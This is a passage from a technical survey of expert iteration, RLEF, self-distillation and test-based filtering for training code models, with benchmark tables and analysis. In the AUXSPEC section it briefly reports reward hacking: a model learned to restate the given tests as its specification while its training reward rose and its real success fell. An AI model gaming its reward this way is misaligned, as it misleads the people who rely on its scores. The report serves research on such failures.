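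log P ≥ Σ_y q(y) log [ p(y | x) r(x, y) / q(y) ]

The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the right side. This q is p(y | x) r(x, y) / P, the model's own distribution with the failing programs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one, and it makes the two sides equal. Sampling programs from the model and discarding the failures draws from exactly this distribution.

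The maximization step keeps q fixed and changes the model. On the right side, only Σ q(y) log p(y | x) depends on the model, and this is the usual fine-tuning loss on the passing programs with its sign reversed. The right side started equal to log P, so if fine-tuning raises it, log P must rise by at least as much.

For example, suppose a model writes one correct program with probability 0.10, another with probability 0.05, and wrong programs the rest of the time. After filtering, the two correct programs make up two thirds and one third of the samples, on average. If fine-tuning then raises the first probability to 0.30 and leaves the second at 0.05, the inequality guarantees at least a 0.31 probability of passing, and the actual probability is 0.35.

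Repeated rounds help because one set of weights has to handle every problem and the samples miss many correct programs. If a model could fit each problem separately, one round would be enough, because it could put all its probability on programs that had passed. If a model passes a problem 1 percent of the time, 64 samples include a passing program 47 percent of the time. If the first round raises its success rate to 3 percent, 64 samples in the second round include one 86 percent of the time. Later rounds can therefore train on problems that earlier rounds left out because no sample passed.

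The guarantee covers only passing the tests on the training problems, and a wrong program may pass them. It also assumes enough samples to represent q and training that improves the fit. A model could satisfy the guarantee fully by memorizing programs.

### The APPS experiment

Singh and colleagues used two of Google's PaLM 2 models, the coding model PaLM 2-S* and the larger PaLM 2-L. For code, they trained on the 2,342 introductory problems in the APPS training set. In each round, the model generated about 150,000 programs, 64 per problem, at temperature 0.7.

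ReST-EM kept at most ten passing programs per problem, so a problem with 60 passing programs counted five times as much as a problem with two, rather than 30 times. With 2,342 training problems, a round could produce at most 23,420 training programs.

Training raised the APPS score by up to 5.6 percentage points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L. Most of the gain came in the first round. Further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, which the team used to check whether the training helped with other problems.

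ReST-EM fine-tunes the base model afresh in each round, whereas ReST continues from the previous round's model. With PaLM 2-S*, the two approaches did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the base model gave much better HumanEval scores. Each restart discards the previous round's weight changes, so drift toward the training problems can't build up over rounds. Progress from earlier rounds carries over only through the new samples.

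### Overfitting after the first round

Test scores on APPS fell in the second round, while scores on the training problems kept rising almost linearly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted because there were so few training problems. Their mathematics experiments support this. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 for training, about three times as many as for code. PaLM 2-L kept improving on MATH, reaching 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three.

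Drawing more samples in one round didn't fully replace the extra rounds. A single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem from the base model scored 40.3 percent. The differences are small, though, and the team ran each experiment only once because of the cost. In another test, training on 4,000 MATH problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which the team thinks may be chance variation. Differences of about a point are therefore weak evidence. The drop on APPS is more convincing because HumanEval scores fell too.

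Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *B-STaR* that gains in earlier work generally faded after three to five rounds. They ran nine shorter rounds on MATH with the open model Mistral-7B, each continuing from the previous model. Accuracy gains slowed, and the correct solutions became much less varied. Pass@k rose at first, then fell almost to the level of a model fine-tuned on human solutions. Their method, which adjusts the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold between rounds, did better than fixed settings on mathematics and code.

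Singh and colleagues found no such decline. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, although the gap was usually largest at k = 1. They ran fewer rounds and restarted from the base model, either of which could explain why their result differed. Neither the mathematics training nor the code training caused a major drop in broader skills, as measured by BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

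### The model's own solutions and human ones

Fine-tuning on the models' own solutions worked much better than fine-tuning on human solutions, especially for PaLM 2-L. The main comparison isn't quite fair, since the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and the human data usually had one. For MATH, the team therefore took about 5,000 problems the model had solved and trained on one solution to each, either the human one or one chosen at random from the model's. The model's solutions still gave the better result, but there is no equal-sized comparison for code.

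One possible reason is that the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own solutions, so training on them changes its style less and more of the training can go toward correctness. However, the smaller PaLM 2-S did better on MATH when trained on several solutions per problem from PaLM 2-L than when trained on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

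### From rounds to continuous updates

In each round of ReST-EM, the samples stay fixed while the model changes, so by the end of the round the model is training on programs that an older version wrote. Zeng and colleagues point out that shortening the rounds and carrying the optimizer's state from one to the next turn the loop into online learning. Online reinforcement learning samples from the current model, updates the weights, and samples again.

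It also usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward for the same problem. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model toward each of eight samples when passing earns a reward of 1. A negative number means training makes the program less likely.

| Samples that pass | Filter: each pass | Filter: each failure | Baseline: each pass | Baseline: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
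| 8 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

With a baseline, problems that the model always solves no longer contribute to the update, and failed samples do whenever another sample passes. The baseline mainly reduces the noise from having only eight samples. It doesn't change the average direction of the update, for the same reason that training on unfiltered samples has no effect on average. The larger differences from filtered fine-tuning come from fresh samples and from rewards or feedback that distinguish between failures.

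The drawback is that the model has to keep generating programs throughout training, which takes a lot of compute at the size of PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Their method, ReST-EM, can generate all the samples for a round before training on them.

### RLEF: several attempts with test feedback

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, used reinforcement learning at Meta to teach models to correct their own programs. The name stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. Each training episode works like this:

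1. The model reads a CodeContests problem and writes a Python program.
2. The system runs the program on the example tests.
3. If it fails, the system adds a message to the conversation with the failed input, the expected output and the actual output, or the error. The model then tries again.
4. After three attempts, or as soon as a program passes the example tests, the system runs the latest program on the hidden tests too.
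5. The reward is 1 if the program passes everything and −1 if it doesn't.

The hidden tests stop a model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs shown in the feedback. Using only the example tests during the conversation also saves time.

Any response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2, because early versions of the model sometimes wrote nonsense before the final attempt. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the model. A second network predicts the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

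The team trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 12,700 problems. Each run took about 20 hours, using 288 GPUs for the smaller model and 2,304 for the larger. In the CodeContests test results below, each model could write three programs per problem and submit one. The three programs were either independent attempts or successive attempts with feedback.

| Model | Independent programs | Attempts with feedback |
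|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often repeated a program that had just failed. After training, feedback added six to ten points. The smaller model got slightly worse at writing independent programs, so its whole gain came from making better use of the extra attempts. (For the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper's text also gives a figure of 38.0 percent rather than 40.1.)

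To check that the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs. They still solved some problems, because trying several different programs helps even without useful feedback.

RLEF greatly reduced the number of samples needed. The 8-billion-parameter model's 16.0 percent is close to the largest AlphaCode model's score with 1,000 samples and ten submissions. Much of that 16.0 percent comes from Llama 3.1 itself, which scored 10.5 percent before RLEF. With 100 programs and ten submissions, RLEF raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 50.3 to 54.5 percent, and the team suspects that the training made the model's programs less varied.

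### Filtered fine-tuning against RLEF

Gehring and colleagues also tried teaching the same skill with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model tried each training problem 100 times, with multiple attempts allowed in each try. The team kept the 313,639 tries that ended in a program passing all the tests, roughly a quarter of the total. They then fine-tuned both models to write the final program given the earlier attempts and feedback. The table shows the share of problems solved with up to three attempts.

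| Model and problems | Before | Filtered fine-tuning | RLEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, validation | 8.9% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| 8B, test | 10.5% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 70B, validation | 25.9% | 27.7% | 37.5% |
| 70B, test | 27.5% | 27.2% | 40.1% |

Filtered fine-tuning gave a small gain on the validation problems and none on the test problems. The number of samples doesn't seem to explain the gap between filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Based on the paper's settings, reinforcement learning used about two million samples for the larger model, compared with about 1.3 million for the filtered set.

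The comparison is also less fair to filtered fine-tuning because that method got only one round, whereas ReST-EM would have sampled again from the improved model. The team mentions no cap on the number of tries kept per problem, so easy problems may have dominated the data. The results show that RLEF beats a single round of filtering by a wide margin, but they don't separate the benefit of fresh samples from the benefit of learning from failures.

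The advantage also seems to depend on the task. When the team used reinforcement learning to train the models for a single attempt without feedback, the 70-billion-parameter model's test score with three independent programs rose only from 25.9 to 27.3 percent, and the smaller model's fell. Filtered fine-tuning did more for the Llama base models, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, than for the instruction-tuned models, which had already learned much of what a single round of filtered data could teach them. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 5.8 percent with solved examples in its prompt and 10.9 percent after fine-tuning.

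### Fine-tuning first

Recent training recipes mostly combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and fine-tuning the model first can help it produce them. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes its fine-tuning on successful attempts as a way to get its model started. In its *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes training a separate specialist model for each domain, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with rewards suited to that domain.

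DeepSeek then combined the specialists by on-policy distillation, which replaced the final reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe. The student model writes responses, and the teacher's probabilities measure how well each token matches what the teacher would have written. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own current output, but it gets a signal for every token instead of one reward at the end.

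Filtering can also come after reinforcement learning, when the improved model can supply better samples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek first explored reinforcement learning without any supervised data, then added a small human-designed set for DeepSeek-R1 to fix the form of the output. After a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks.

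Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned their 30-billion-parameter contest model before reinforcement learning. The 550-billion-parameter one had already been through reinforcement learning, and they fine-tuned it on 477,642 solutions as the final stage. For both models, they drew more solutions for harder problems. This addresses the same imbalance as the ReST-EM cap, but by adding hard examples instead of discarding easy ones.

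### AUXSPEC: expert iteration in 2026

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for both stages. Its models write formal specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A specification states which inputs are legal and which outputs are correct. For sorting, it would require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input.

The team pairs each specification with an executable version, so tests can check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. The filter also uses language models as judges, partly to catch specifications that just restate a solution. The team also trains its models to write the programs in Lean and to repair rejected work.

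The fine-tuning set has 19,492 examples. About two thirds come from a pipeline of stronger models, mainly Kimi-K3. The rest come from three rounds of expert iteration with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Qwen could try to repair its errors up to eight times, or 16 in the last round. In the first round, 2,268 of 5,239 attempts succeeded, 685 of them without a repair, so allowing repairs more than tripled the number of successes.

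At each stage, the team went back to the base model, as in ReST-EM, but fine-tuned it on all the data collected so far. The scores are pass@4 on 300 held-out problems.

| Training data | Problems | Examples | Specifications | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 2,687 | 7,993 | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| After round 1 | 2,733 | 11,811 | 39.3% | 52.0% |
| After rounds 2 and 3, with new problems | 3,993 | 19,492 | 47.3% | 48.7% |

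The first round added few new problems, so most of its gain probably came from more examples for problems the model had already seen. The later rounds improved results on specifications but not on programs. The team added about 1,260 new problems at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of repetition. The first two rounds also sampled from the same model, on different problems, so the sampling model changed only once.

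Reinforcement learning then used 8,579 additional problems. The next table shows single-sample scores before training and after each stage. It includes AIME, a mathematics contest, to measure skills outside the training task.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, specifications | 0.2% | 10.1% | 58.6% |
| 27B, specifications | 4.5% | 18.7% | 65.7% |
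| 9B, HumanEval+ | 86.6% | 63.9% | 88.6% |
| 27B, HumanEval+ | 92.5% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| 9B, AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 25.6% | 52.2% |
| 27B, AIME 2025 | 84.1% | 31.0% | 69.3% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the 27-billion-parameter model ended up ahead of Claude Opus 5, which scored 57.7 percent on specifications. Fine-tuning badly damaged the models' other skills, and reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. ReST-EM caused no such damage. One difference is that most of this team's examples came from other models. The team also condensed long reasoning into short summaries, which may have taught the models to think too briefly about mathematics.

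The weakest models still seem to have needed fine-tuning first. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, none of the untrained model's 1,200 specifications compiled. Fine-tuning raised its success rate to only 1.2 percent, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.0 percent.

Wang and colleagues also gave partial rewards to failures. A specification that didn't compile earned 0.1, one that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.2, and one that only the final judge rejected earned 0.4. The model wrote a group of 16 specifications for each task. For the 27-billion-parameter model, all 16 failed in 37 percent of groups. The model could learn nothing from those groups with a filter or a pass-or-fail reward, but with partial rewards, 88 percent of them still contained differences in reward that it could learn from.

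In a run without the judges in its reward, the 9-billion-parameter model learned to restate the given tests as the specification. Its real success rate fell from 35.8 to 20.0 percent over 50 steps while its training reward kept rising.

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses, failed here. When the team used the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model to teach the 9-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's pass@4 on specifications fell from 24.3 to 5.3 percent. Both models had been trained on the same data, so the larger one had little new to teach, and the smaller one increasingly wrote specifications in one form that often didn't compile.

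After reinforcement learning, the final model solved 88.2 percent of the specification problems with eight samples per problem, while the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model solved 85.7 percent with 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the model more likely to write solutions it could already find with enough samples. When both models had 256 samples, the final model solved 33 of the 300 problems that the fine-tuned model didn't, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the final model didn't. The team didn't run further rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the 8,579 extra problems for comparison, so some of this gain may come from those problems rather than from reinforcement learning.

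## OpenCodeReasoning: when filtering lowered the score

When earlier researchers compared programs that had passed tests with unfiltered ones, models learned more from the programs that had passed. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia found the opposite in *OpenCodeReasoning*. Their fine-tuned model scored lower when they kept only the solutions that passed the tests. It also scored higher after training on failed solutions than on the same number of passing ones.

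### Training on reasoning traces

The OpenCodeReasoning dataset has 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 contest problems from CodeContests, APPS and two other public collections. More than half of the solutions are to Codeforces problems. DeepSeek-R1 generated all the solutions at temperature 0.6, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens each. The team checked that each response had a reasoning trace and a program with valid syntax, but didn't require the program to pass any tests.

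A reasoning trace is a reasoning model's chain of thought, in which it may restate the problem, try an idea, check it on an example, find a mistake and start again. Finished programs don't include these steps. A model trained on traces learns to write them out, so it can use more computation on a hard problem before giving its final program.

The trace also makes up most of the training example, but the tests check only the program. The loss is summed over every token of the response, so if a trace has 8,000 tokens and the program has 400, the tests check less than 5 percent of the tokens that contribute to the loss.

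Fine-tuning on the full dataset, with no reinforcement learning, brought the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 close to DeepSeek-R1. It scored 61.8 percent on LiveCodeBench and 24.6 percent on CodeContests, compared with 65.6 and 26.2 percent for R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 51.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.0 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Scores were still rising at the full size of the dataset, and the largest gains came from adding new, varied and difficult problems.

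### The filtering experiment

Ahmad and colleagues tested the effect of filtering with the 445,618 solutions to CodeContests problems, because those problems come with tests. Of these solutions, 151,251 (34 percent) passed. The team then fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on three versions of the data.

| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
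| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

The LiveCodeBench version had 279 problems, so the model solved about 20 fewer with filtering, and about 15 more when trained on failed solutions instead of passing ones. The differences were much smaller on the 165 test problems of CodeContests, where filtering lowered the number solved by about two, and the advantage of the failed solutions was a third of a problem, which is too small to mean anything. OpenCodeReasoning averages over many samples per problem but reports only one result for each training set, so it's unclear how much retraining the models would change the scores.

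*OpenCodeReasoning* left its dataset unfiltered, putting variety of problems ahead of correct solutions. Nvidia's follow-up, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), covers 34,125 problems and adds a model's critiques of the solutions, but it includes test results for only some of the solutions.

### Fewer solutions and easier problems

The filter made the solutions more correct, but it also threw away two thirds of the data. That loss alone can lower the score, even when the remaining examples are better. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) fine-tuned small models on a larger model's worked answers to questions about dates. Of the examples that reached the right answer, 28 percent used faulty reasoning. Removing those by hand made the small models 5 to 11 percent worse. But when both sets were cut to the same size, the models trained on the hand-checked examples did 5 to 8 percent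 better.

Training on all the solutions may have worked better than training on only the passing ones partly because there was more data. But the failed and passing sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain why training on the failed solutions gave better results.

The two sets had different problems, though. A model fails more often on hard problems, so most failed solutions come from hard problems and most passing ones from easy problems. Suppose a model writes 60 solutions for each of three problems, one easy problem that it solves 80 percent of the time and two hard ones that it solves 10 percent of the time. Then 33 percent of its solutions pass, which is close to the real figure.

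| | All | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to the easy problem | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Solutions to the hard problems | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Share from hard problems | 67% | 20% | 90% |

Ahmad and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted the solutions by difficulty, and they offer it as the explanation for their result. The experiment therefore compares correct solutions to easier problems with incorrect solutions to harder ones. It can't show whether training on a wrong solution helps more than training on a right solution to the same problem. The paper doesn't report how many different problems each set covered, so a loss of variety could also be part of the explanation.

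The CodeContests results don't fit this explanation very well. If the failed solutions helped by giving the model practice on hard problems, their advantage should probably be largest on the harder benchmark. Instead, it nearly disappeared on CodeContests, where the model solved only about one problem in six. Perhaps correct solutions matter more on such problems and cancel out the benefit of practice, but OpenCodeReasoning didn't test this.

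Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. Training on only correct solutions worked better for easy problems, but training on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions scored 1.66 percent higher on the hard problems of a 2024 contest. Since 88 percent of their training examples were hard, they decided not to filter by correctness. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence.

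### What a failed solution can still teach

A trace can be useful even if its final program fails. The model may have interpreted the problem correctly, rejected a method that would be too slow, and found the right algorithm, then made a mistake with the last item in a list. A filter that checks only the final program discards all of that reasoning. It also keeps traces with thousands of tokens of unfocused reasoning that happen to end in a working program.

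Ahmad and colleagues used a language model to label each part of the reasoning traces in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. Self-checking was more common in the correct solutions for 58 percent of problems, and so was breaking the problem into smaller goals. Backtracking, proposing new ideas, restating the problem and solving a simpler version first showed no significant difference. By this rough measure, training on failed traces exposes a model to much the same kinds of reasoning as training on successful ones. But the labels describe only the kind of step, so a trace with many sensible-looking checks could still contain bad arithmetic.

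The form of a trace can affect training separately from its final answer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 traces that keep branching to new approaches without following any of them far. Removing the 10 percent of traces that branched most raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.5 percent for Qwen3-8B and 3.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the longest traces instead helped less, so shorter training examples don't fully explain the gain.

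### Errors in the labels

Some solutions in the Nvidia experiment were probably mislabeled. CodeContests has an average of about 193 generated tests per problem, but the team ran at most 50 to save compute. If a bug shows up on 2 percent of tests, a program with that bug has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 independent tests and a 2 percent chance of passing 193. The passing set therefore contained more wrong programs than it would have if the team had run all the tests.

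The failing set may have contained correct programs, since CodeContests has illegal inputs and problems that need a special checker. How many depends on what the team meant by solutions that "fail all tests". If they meant solutions that failed at least one test, a single bad test would have been enough to put a correct program in the set. If they meant solutions that failed every test, few correct programs would have ended up there.

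These errors make the two sets more alike, so they could hide a benefit of training on correct solutions. But the errors alone couldn't plausibly make failed solutions better training data than passing ones. The difference in problems between the two sets more likely explains that result.

### OpenCodeInstruct: sets of equal size

At about the same time, Nvidia released another dataset, *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), with simpler tasks and no long reasoning traces. It contains five million programming questions with solutions, all written by models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the solutions and ten tests for each, and rated each solution's quality from 1 to 5. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 500,000 examples chosen in four ways.

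| Examples | Average share of tests passed | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.4% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Failed every test | 0% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Passed every test | 100% | 83.1% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 70.4% |
| Top rating from the model | 77.4% | 84.8% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 71.4% |

Here, training on passing solutions worked better than training on failed ones on every benchmark, with a gain of about five problems on HumanEval. It worked only slightly better than training on randomly chosen solutions, with a gain of at most one problem on HumanEval and HumanEval+. The random solutions already passed 72 percent of their tests on average, so filtering had less room to improve the data than it did with the Nvidia contest data.

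The team thinks the gain was small because the filter removed whole questions, including some with correct solutions and bad tests. The model wrote the tests, and the team attributes many of the complete failures to incorrect tests or to programs that ran out of time. Choosing by the model's rating avoided this problem and worked best, even though the same model had written the solutions. But the four sets contained different questions, so the ratings may have favored better questions as well as better solutions.

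### OpenThoughts3: filtering or keeping everything

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for reasoning data, then used it to build the OpenThoughts3 dataset. To compare answer filters for code, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The table shows the average score on three contest benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

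| Answers kept | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 27.4 |
| Those with code marked as Python | 31,600 | 27.8 |
| Those most like R1's contest answers, by a text classifier | 31,600 | 27.2 |
| The longest | 31,600 | 26.9 |
| Those that agree with the majority | 31,600 | 26.6 |
| Those that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 31,600 | 25.5 |
| Random | 31,600 | 25.1 |

No filter clearly beat keeping everything, so OpenCodeReasoning didn't filter answers in its final dataset. But the unfiltered set was twice as large. At equal size, keeping the answers with Python code beat a random sample by 2.7 points, several times the standard error. So some filters did pick better examples, which roughly made up for training on half as many. Filtering by whether GPT-4o-mini judged the answer correct added only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

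None of these filters ran the programs. In a separate experiment, the team had GPT-4o-mini write a unit test for each answer that contained Python, and trained on 16,000 examples with or without filtering by these tests. Filtering lowered the scores on all three benchmarks, with LiveCodeBench falling from 38.5 to 36.0 percent. The filter didn't apply to answers without Python, so it probably raised their share of the training data. That could have caused some of the loss, since selecting for Python code worked well in the other experiment.

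The benefit of checking may also depend on the size of the model. An earlier version of the dataset included only answers that had passed a check. Guha and colleagues compared it with an unchecked version and found that checking lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average code score from 24.2 to 21.8, but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 43.8 to 45.8. They also checked mathematics and science answers, and code made up less than a fifth of the data, so the code solutions may not have caused either change.

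Their comparison of teachers also suggests that good training data takes more than correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9 points higher than QwQ-32B on one of the contest benchmarks, but training on QwQ-32B's answers gave a higher average code score, 29.5 compared with 27.2 for R1's.

### Does a solution have to pass every test?

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise between strict filtering and no filtering by keeping any solution that passed most of its tests. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on 70,000 synthetic examples plus 70,000 contest examples that were the same in every run. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic solutions and the tests. The team trained each version three times and averaged the results over benchmarks in four programming languages.

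They first varied how many tests a solution had to pass. Requiring two instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it. Each extra test removed more of the hard problems, so the model learned from easier ones, as in the Nvidia experiment.

Tests written by a model can be wrong, so requiring a program to pass every test also rejects some correct programs. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A correct program then passes all eight tests 66 percent of the time, but passes at least six of them 99 percent of the time. Requiring only six passes may also let through programs with small bugs, so the looser rule improves recall but lowers precision.

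Gureja and colleagues varied the share of tests a solution had to pass from 10 to 100 percent, always using 70,000 synthetic examples. Requiring 60 to 80 percent generally gave the best results, but the benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a fairly hard benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100 to 70 percent raised the score by 1 point when the tests targeted edge cases, but reduced it by 0.5 points when the tests were basic.

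The paper attributes this to basic tests being too weak to catch bad programs under a looser rule. The comparison also has an arithmetic problem. The prompt asked for at least three basic tests, and when the model wrote only three, a program had to pass all of them to reach 70 percent, so the looser rule was the same as the strict one.

A review by human programmers supports the idea that strict filtering loses good solutions. They checked the basic tests for 300 Python examples and found only 21 percent of them both correct and complete. Another 54 percent were correct but missed important cases. Of the programs that had failed the model's tests, 49 percent passed tests written by junior experts. Some of those programs may still be wrong, but discarding them all because of bad tests would lose a lot of data.

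The looser rule probably let in more hard problems too, so part of its benefit may have come from the problems rather than from the rescued solutions. To separate the two effects, the team collected one passing and one failing solution to each problem, about 41,000 examples in total. On average, the "correct" solutions passed 85 percent of their tests and the "incorrect" ones passed 5 percent. Training on the correct solutions gave a score 3 points higher than training on the incorrect ones, so correctness helped when the problems were the same. This result applies only to problems for which the teacher produced both kinds of solution, which excludes the hardest ones.

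Changing the difficulty of the problems had a larger effect. When 40 percent of the synthetic examples were hard and 20 percent easy, the model scored 6 points higher than with those shares reversed. If correctness and difficulty had effects of about the same size in the Nvidia data as they did here, a filter could easily have lowered the score by removing hard problems, even though the solutions it kept were better.

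Harder problems don't always help, though. When Guha and colleagues selected the code questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, the average code score was 27.7, compared with 28.6 for a random selection. The questions came from programming contests and code golf, where people compete to write the shortest program, so a random selection may already have been hard enough.

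## Simple self-distillation: training on unchecked samples

Filtering can lower a model's score if it removes too many hard problems. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple described a method with no filter, which they call simple self-distillation (SSD). They trained six models on programs the models had written themselves, without running any of the programs, and all six models got better at contest problems.

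Other methods called self-distillation show a second copy of the model the correct answer or test feedback, and train the first copy to match its predictions. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one of these methods lowered scores on new coding problems. SSD doesn't use correct answers or test feedback.

### The method

Zhang and colleagues took 10,168 contest problems from a public dataset and used only the problem statements. For each model, they followed four steps:

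1. Draw one solution per problem at a chosen temperature, cutting off unlikely tokens at every step.
2. Remove empty answers and single-line stubs.
3. Fine-tune the same model on the rest with the usual loss.
4. Sample from the fine-tuned model at a separately chosen temperature.

Two common rules for truncation, which cuts off unlikely tokens, are top-k, which keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Qwen3-30B-Instruct generated its training samples at temperature 1.6 with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. Truncation keeps this high temperature from producing very unlikely tokens. Training on unchecked samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation would have no effect on average at first.

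### Results for six models

The main benchmark was a version of LiveCodeBench v6 with 131 problems from February to May 2025. The team estimated these scores from ten samples per problem.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Hard problems, pass@5 before | Hard problems, pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 31.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 16.5% | 34.1% |
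| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

The largest gain, for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, is about 17 problems. The model's pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones. Over all problems, its pass@5 rose from 53.5 to 71.6 percent, a larger gain than in pass@1, so the training didn't just make the model repeat its most likely answer.

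The two Qwen thinking models, which write out their reasoning first, gained only about three and four problems. On a second set of 374 older problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained 0.8 points. These models started from higher scores, but they were also trained more mildly. The team sampled from them at temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 and trained them for 300 steps, compared with 2,500 for the instruct models. At 32 solutions per step, that is about one pass through the data instead of eight.

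GPT-OSS-20B, another thinking model, gained more. But the team used truncation only when testing the fine-tuned version, so some of the gain may come from truncation.

Training only on contest problems had little effect on the 30-billion-parameter models' other skills, but the smaller models got clearly worse at some tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 31.7 percent on a version of HumanEval for shell scripts, and from 61.3 to 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Llama nearly stopped solving AIME problems because it often wrote a block of code when the answer had to be a number.

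### Could a better temperature do the same?

Since SSD changes how the decoder samples, adjusting the temperature might produce the same gains without any training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying many temperatures on the original models. Across these temperatures, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3 and 43.5 percent, far below the fine-tuned model.

| Model | SSD's gain over the recommended settings | SSD's gain over the best temperature |
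|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Tuning the temperature recovered less than a tenth of the gain for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, but about half of it for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The Thinking model's remaining gain of 1.1 points amounts to between one and two problems. The team doesn't describe a separate set of problems for choosing the fine-tuned models' settings. If it chose those settings on the test problems, the reported gains are somewhat too high, though that could hardly account for a 12-point gain.

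### Forks and locks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a conflict between two kinds of position in a program. Suppose a model is writing a function that looks for a number in a sorted list:

```python
def contains(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return True
```

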